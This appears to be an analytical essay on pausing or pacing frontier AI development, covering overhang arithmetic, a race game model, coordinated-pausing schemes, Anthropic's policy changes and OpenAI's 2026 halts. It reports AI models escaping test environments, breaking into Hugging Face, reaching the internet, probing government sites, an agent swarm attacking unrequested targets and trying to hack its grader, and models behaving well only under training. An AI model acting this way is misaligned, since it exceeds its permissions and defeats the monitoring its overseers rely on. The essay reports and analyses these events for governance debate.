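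During a six-month pause, people could have continued to use GPT-4 and build products with it, and would have lost only the extra benefit of a better model for half a year. A longer pause would do more harm, and one lasting decades could delay medical treatments until they were too late for millions of people. Supporters of a long pause therefore need a much larger estimate of the danger than supporters of a short one. Going ahead with a technology can also do harm. LeCun, who used printing as an example, acknowledged that it contributed to a couple of centuries of religious wars in Europe.

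### Whether safety researchers need more powerful models

Belrose thought a pause would harm alignment research, which it was meant to help. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they test it and fix what goes wrong. During a pause, alignment researchers could do this only with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well".

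She cited the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mainly on theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. Progress came when companies began training large models with human feedback, which made them both safer and more useful. She concluded that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, and expected a pause to bring another "winter" for safety research.

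The comparison with the years before 2020 is flawed because researchers then had almost nothing to experiment on, while during a pause they would have had GPT-4. An essay on Planned Obsolescence predicted that five years of work on existing models would answer many open questions. It is less clear how much of that work researchers outside OpenAI could have done, since OpenAI had not disclosed even GPT-4's size.

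A commenter on Belrose's post questioned whether human feedback had made models safer at all, since training a model to behave politely may only teach it to play a nicer character, without changing what it would do in other circumstances. Belrose had addressed this kind of worry in the post with what she called the "white box" argument. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She thought training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help the model score well. Commenters objected that a model could behave well throughout training and still act differently elsewhere, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell whether it would.

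Later events have weakened the case for her optimism about alignment. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, which was the subject of an online post by August 2026, describes how researchers' mood changed after a string of incidents, chiefly a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the change also gives some support to her point about testing, since stopping at GPT-4 would have prevented both the incidents and what researchers learned from them.

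### The compute overhang

Because a pause on training would not stop chip production, companies could keep buying chips during the pause and then use them all when it ended, which would allow a sudden jump in the size of training runs. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

Suppose that the largest training run a company can afford grows by a factor of g each year, and that the pause does not slow this growth. After a pause of T years, the first new run can be larger than the last one by a factor of

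jump = g^T

If training compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), it jumps by a factor of 2 after a six-month pause and 64 after a three-year pause. At Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4-fold annual growth, the factors are 2.1 and 85. Cottier estimated that GPT-4 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, so a three-year pause could end with a jump of roughly that size. Belrose feared that such a jump would lead to a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that researchers have no time to find and correct its faults. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such scenarios.

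The jump in the size of training runs after a three-year pause would not by itself put developers ahead of where they would have been without one, because training runs would have grown by the same factor over those years anyway. But a pause would eliminate the intermediate models, which would have given researchers and the public a chance to adjust in stages. The overhang therefore makes a pause worse than no pause only if those models would have taught people more about safety than they could learn in three years with the old ones.

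The calculation also assumes that companies go on increasing their budgets for training they are not allowed to do. Belrose used a slower measure, the computing power that a given sum buys, which had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. That is growth of about 1.3-fold a year, or 16-fold in ten years. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending instead, so the jump depends heavily on what happens to budgets:

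| Assumption during the pause | Growth a year | Jump after six months | Jump after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute a company can afford keeps growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate | 4.4 | 2.1 | 85 |
| Budget for a training run doubles each year, and chips improve at Belrose's rate | 2.6 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Budget for a training run stays the same, and chips improve at Belrose's rate | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

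Budgets would probably grow more slowly during a pause, since investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs. But budgets might still grow, because companies would need chips to run existing models for their customers. They could switch some of those chips to training later.

Governments could also lift the pause gradually. If affordable training runs kept growing fourfold a year and regulators raised the limit eightfold a year, developers would take six years to use up a 64-fold overhang. Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to such a schedule, and Barnett warned that a war could make a government lift the ban overnight.

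Some progress would also come gradually during the pause rather than in the final jump, because developers could use better algorithms in the training runs that the rules still allow.

The overhang is a weak objection to a six-month pause, because a factor of about two is small compared with the differences between successive generations of models. It is a serious objection to a pause of several years, unless governments also restrict chips or control how the pause ends.

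### Rival countries

The technology investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune, asked, "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Center for Data Innovation, which Fortune described as a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank, argued that the United States should speed up AI development rather than pause it. Belrose thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely because each country could gain economic and military power by refusing to join, or by joining and continuing in secret.

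She expected that if only some Western countries paused, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, and other governments would try to take the lead. As those other countries caught up, the paused countries would come under pressure to resume quickly, which would make a gradual end to the pause less likely.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, replies that China has regulated AI more strictly than almost any other country. China's strict rules on chatbots show that its government is willing to restrain Chinese companies, but they are no evidence that it would give up training more powerful models.

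In the debate's comments, another participant called the partial pause Belrose described a "giant straw man", because the people she was answering wanted national measures to lead to an international agreement. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that the agreement will follow. It is fair to ask what would happen if it didn't, and her opponents did not really answer.

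The two sides also argued about precedents. One commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one in the past 150 years had effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, useful in the short term, and either profitable or of military value. Someone replied that CFCs, the industrial chemicals that countries banned worldwide, and human cloning were counterexamples. These cases show that governments sometimes give up a useful technology together, but neither closely matches AI. Industry could replace CFCs at a higher price, and cloning people offers no obvious military advantage.

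### The race as a game

Whether a country should stop depends partly on what its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

In their model, a state that wins safely receives 1. If its rival wins safely, it receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a cost C. A winner that paused always keeps control, but one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state's expected payoff is

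P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that it keeps control if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Both equal 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. One state's payoffs are then:

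| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would be better off if they paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause usually have in mind.

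When C is 4, a state does better by matching its rival's choice to pause or race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the problem becomes one of trust. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races. For these states, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the trust problem when C reaches about 1.6, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when C reaches about 8.9.

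An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, it should pause at any C above about 1.4, even if the weaker state races. But the weaker state should keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because taking risks is its best chance of winning. Between those values, only the leader pauses. If the winner's advantage is smaller, all these thresholds are lower.

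The model probably overstates the appeal of pausing alone, because it gives a state that pauses about an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, which is implausibly high for a country that has stopped development. If a paused state had no chance of winning, the same payoff formula would make racing the better response to a racing rival at any value of C, because the rival would expose both states to the same 15 per cent risk anyway. A joint pause would still be stable for equal rivals if C were above about 2.3. Under this more realistic assumption, fear of catastrophe can make states want an agreement but cannot make either stop alone, and each would need to be able to check that the other had stopped.

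Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies in other ways. States choose only once, whereas real governments can change course, and the model leaves out companies and elections. The 15 per cent risk is their own estimate, based on surveys of experts.

A government's choice depends on how much harm its leaders believe AI could do, and Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey counts against LeCun's claim in 2023 that few people really believed in such scenarios. They also point to Biden's executive order, the British summit and the new government institutes for AI safety. These are weaker evidence, because a government gives up much less by adopting reporting rules or holding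 summits than by dropping out of a race. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues note that critics of the 2025 call for a prohibition cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

In August 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* said that a pause or slowdown seemed "pretty likely" because of that year's incidents. Its writer had supported a pause but became more wary after talking to a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. Greater fear of AI may make governments more willing to pause development, but it does not ensure that they can act together or determine what developers will do afterwards.

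## Companies that promised to pause, and OpenAI's halts in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop at once, whatever their models could do. Under a conditional pause, a company instead promises to stop if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the company's safeguards are not adequate for it. Until then the company carries on, so the promise places little immediate burden on it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists commitments to halt development among the features that company policies share.

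In most cases the company itself decides which capabilities are dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

### A scheme for stopping together

So that no company would have to stop alone, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a failed test at one company should stop work at all of them. They wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and set out five steps:

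1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same activities.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
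5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

They left the hardest definitions open, including what counts as failing and how similar two models must be for a pause to cover both. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is less agreement than it seems, because people who accept the principle can still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

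The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a company stop:

| Version | What commits companies to pausing | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, though employees may blow the whistle | Each company |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | The other companies | The companies together |
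| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same outside auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least. A company could choose tests that its models would pass, and a single company that refused to take part might cause severe harm. They thought that a mutual auditor was the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and that governments should eventually require pauses by law. A contract is weaker than a law because a company can break it and pay the penalty, and may well do so if the model is worth billions of dollars.

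Companies could also abuse the scheme. The leading developer might raise a false alarm to hold up its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett were less worried about China catching up, partly because they thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That assumption now looks wrong, given Alibaba's plans for superintelligence.

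Alaga and Schuett's warning that safety tests can themselves be dangerous has held up better. Evaluators have to try to make a model do something dangerous to find out whether it can, and Alaga and Schuett compared some of these tests to experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. In July 2026, an OpenAI security test turned into a real break-in.

### The competition-law problem

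Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict competition. If the leading AI developers agreed to hold back their next models, even for safety reasons, customers would have fewer products to choose from. Alaga and Schuett write that such an agreement might break Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union or Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. They add that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence for an anticompetitive agreement.

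They suggest several ways round the problem. Companies could each promise to pause without discussing it with one another. A company that found a dangerous capability could tell its rivals without saying whether it planned to stop. But a company that cannot ask what its rivals will do has less assurance that they will stop too. An auditor who deals with each company separately would be a better solution, since the auditor could tell the others about a failed test.

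Alaga and Schuett are not competition lawyers and did not try to settle whether a pausing agreement would be illegal. Governments could remove the doubt by granting a limited exemption, as they have in other industries. They could also require the pause themselves, so the companies would not need an agreement.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made the best-known conditional promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, days before the six months requested in the open letter ran out. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time in level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

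Anthropic committed to test its models at least every time effective training compute rose fourfold. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In October 2024, it revised the policy to widen this exception. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because it reasoned that it would then add little to the overall risk.

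The policy affected a release in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the level 3 threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready. A conditional promise should work this way, since the prospect of a delay gives a company a reason to prepare. But the release did not test whether Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

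Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026. It argued there that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It continued, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models. Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

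Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Perrigo that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests had often proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that companies probably couldn't achieve some of the security needed at the higher levels without government help, and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

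The argument about competitors is reasonable and follows the logic of the race game, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The new condition is also much easier to escape. When several companies have models of similar strength, Anthropic's leaders can truthfully say that it is not in the lead, yet that is when each company is most tempted to cut corners.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Perrigo he liked the emphasis on open reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

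Anthropic faced harsher criticism on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause, and they counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

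The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they cannot all have wanted Anthropic to pause. Their statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular policy. In Anthropic's defence, it changed its promise openly rather than breaking it in secret. But competitors and the public cannot rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive, which is a good argument for Alaga and Schuett's legal version.

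### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August 2026

OpenAI's commitment, which is voluntary pausing in Alaga and Schuett's terms, is in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

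In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

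On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. *OpenAI Continues to Pause Frontier Model Training*, a Chinese news report by Yang, quoted Altman as saying that no single event had led to the decision. Researchers had seen capabilities rise faster than they expected, along with varying degrees of misalignment.

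By the time of the announcement, some training had resumed, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said that before starting it, the company would use smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, but did not say how much evidence would be enough to go ahead. Much of the work on Astra was also on hold until OpenAI moved it into more secure computing environments.

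These measures were closer to slowing development than to pausing it, since OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. If the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

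OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI kept the model and prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

### The halt of September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet from an environment that was meant to be offline. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the model first got through, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts.

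OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would start again only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the system to look for more weaknesses. It told Stan's readers in its incident report that it would never resume training the model involved.

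The halt was wider than the one in August but shorter. OpenAI later said it lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, but the company at first stopped only the affected run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision to halt development hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September. If that is right, the full halt lasted about six days.

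Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that training resumed in offline environments. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wanted this documentation to develop into safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power, but conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous for AI.

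OpenAI described the lasting changes on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarised them:

- Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models regularly try to break out.
- If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work automatically.
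- Once someone orders a job to stop, a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. It also cuts off frontier research models if the central system itself becomes unavailable.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before public release.

The drop from two and a half hours to 35 seconds is a smaller improvement than it seems, because OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from the order to stop, whereas the September delay ran from the alert. The automatic pause, which failed in September, matters more.

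### What the halts cost

OpenAI's halts are good evidence that a leading company can stop its most advanced training at short notice and start again. OpenAI did this under commercial pressure, although critics had said in 2023 that competition made such a pause unrealistic. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, another Chinese report, noted that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

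OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it published no total, and Yang reported that its executives would not estimate the delay. OpenAI did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. That extra computing is still needed after a halt ends, so safer training may eventually be a bigger burden on OpenAI than the days it lost.

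The delay to new products seems to have been modest. According to Liu, Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release a model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, but by 18 November it had published risk ratings for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Such short halts show little about the dangers of a long one. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the training compute a company can afford rises by about 5 per cent in 11 days, so no meaningful compute overhang could build up. The halts were also too short for investors to withdraw their money or for researchers to leave for a competitor.

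Outsiders also had no way to check what OpenAI had stopped. Liu reported suspicions online that other laboratories might learn to blame safety when they stopped a training run that was going badly. It seems unlikely that OpenAI did this in September, because it published an embarrassing account of how long it had taken to react. But a pause by all companies could not rely on each company's own account.

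The restart conditions were unusually easy to meet, too. In September OpenAI had to close a known security gap and test the repair, which its engineers could do in days. Nobody could say how long a pause would last if companies had to show that a much more capable model was aligned before resuming. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since an escaped model can expose it to lawsuits. In November California sued it over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had left their test environments, EconoTimes reported.

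OpenAI tested, stopped, investigated and resumed, much as Alaga and Schuett had proposed, but it had no agreement that its competitors would stop too. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that the halt had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise.

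## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic both complained that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors, and in 2026 several groups proposed ways to slow all companies down together. Most wanted pacing development rather than pausing it. Their main worry was that AI systems had begun to do a good deal of AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, development could accelerate until people can no longer follow or control it.

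### The laboratory employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require.

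The 2026 statement makes a modest request. It asks for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A person could therefore sign it while thinking that no slowdown was needed yet. The 2023 letter asked for an immediate halt, and few prominent researchers at the leading laboratories signed it. The 2026 statement had 1,224 signatures from frontier laboratories a day after publication, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The count later reached 1,386.

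Some of the extra support must have come from the smaller commitment involved, since a company gives up nothing by endorsing research into tools. But opinion inside the companies had also changed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no laboratory could risk starting one alone. One signatory cautioned that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Both points apply to everything proposed since.

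### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies already had to start slowing down, although he expected progress to "still seem fast".

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars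 of damage.

Critics of a pause have long asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He says slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

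Amodei is probably right that researchers can learn more from the models of 2026, which misbehave in ways worth studying. But he is too dismissive of a pause in 2023. A Planned Obsolescence essay was already calling GPT-4's arrival a golden age for alignment work, and a pause then would also have given governments time to build the kind of oversight he now wants set up quickly.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

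1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, which is the competition-law problem that Alaga and Schuett raised in 2023.
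3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. That step matters because outsiders could not check OpenAI's halts or any pause under the 2023 letter.

### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Three of Amodei's rivals responded within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records their responses. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and now ran SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay and added, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

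Of the three, only Altman is on record as promising to act. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to work on safety.

None of them named a rate of progress, a date or a limit, so they could all agree with Amodei's direction while holding different ideas of what "slow" means, much as Altman could sign the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. It's a fair test of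 sincerity, though a sincere company could fail it because it feared its competitors.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law based on five principles. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes many of the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
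2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could make this period much longer.
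5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A government with that power could pause development at a single company, so his framework is stronger than the word "pacing" suggests.

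He nevertheless rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, the company would stop building it. This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic dropped in February, which tied a pause to test results, because nobody outside the company can tell when its leaders have changed their minds.

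Amodei is also firm that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that following the law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Amodei asks for less on liability than the Future of Life Institute did in 2023. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas the institute wanted them to pay for harm even without negligence.

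The essay is also hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism. Its position will become clear when a bill comes to a vote.

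### What Anthropic has agreed to do

No law obliges Anthropic to slow down, but it has made several voluntary commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported the main ones:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.
- It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
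- METR assesses its models and safety practices, under an agreement from October.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement, unlike OpenAI's halt in September. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is a concrete example of what a company does with extra time, although fixing security issues is more routine than solving alignment.

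Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but his own company, Anthropic, has adopted only 14 days, "as an experiment". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström thought the proposal was to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop the car. After the second, he revised the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

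Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to companies policing themselves. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He concentrates on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, and that those who earn as much will depend on people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

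Karpf's argument is a good reason not to rely on evaluators whom a company can send away, but a less persuasive reason not to have them. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Legislators and competitors could hardly have been confident of this if they had heard it only from the company. The government has since taken up part of the idea. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Karpf's question about who pays is still open, since the developers do the hiring.

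### How a speed limit could work

A speed limit on AI development has to measure something, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested training compute. But a cap on pre-training would now miss much of the progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports two warnings from Anthropic. A cap on pre-training would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the time to find better ways of training.

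A waiting period avoids this problem because it applies to a finished model, however the company made it. While the company waits, its researchers carry on with the previous model, so it loses less time than the wait lasts. Suppose that research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of w days then sets the company back by

delay = w × (1 − 1/m)

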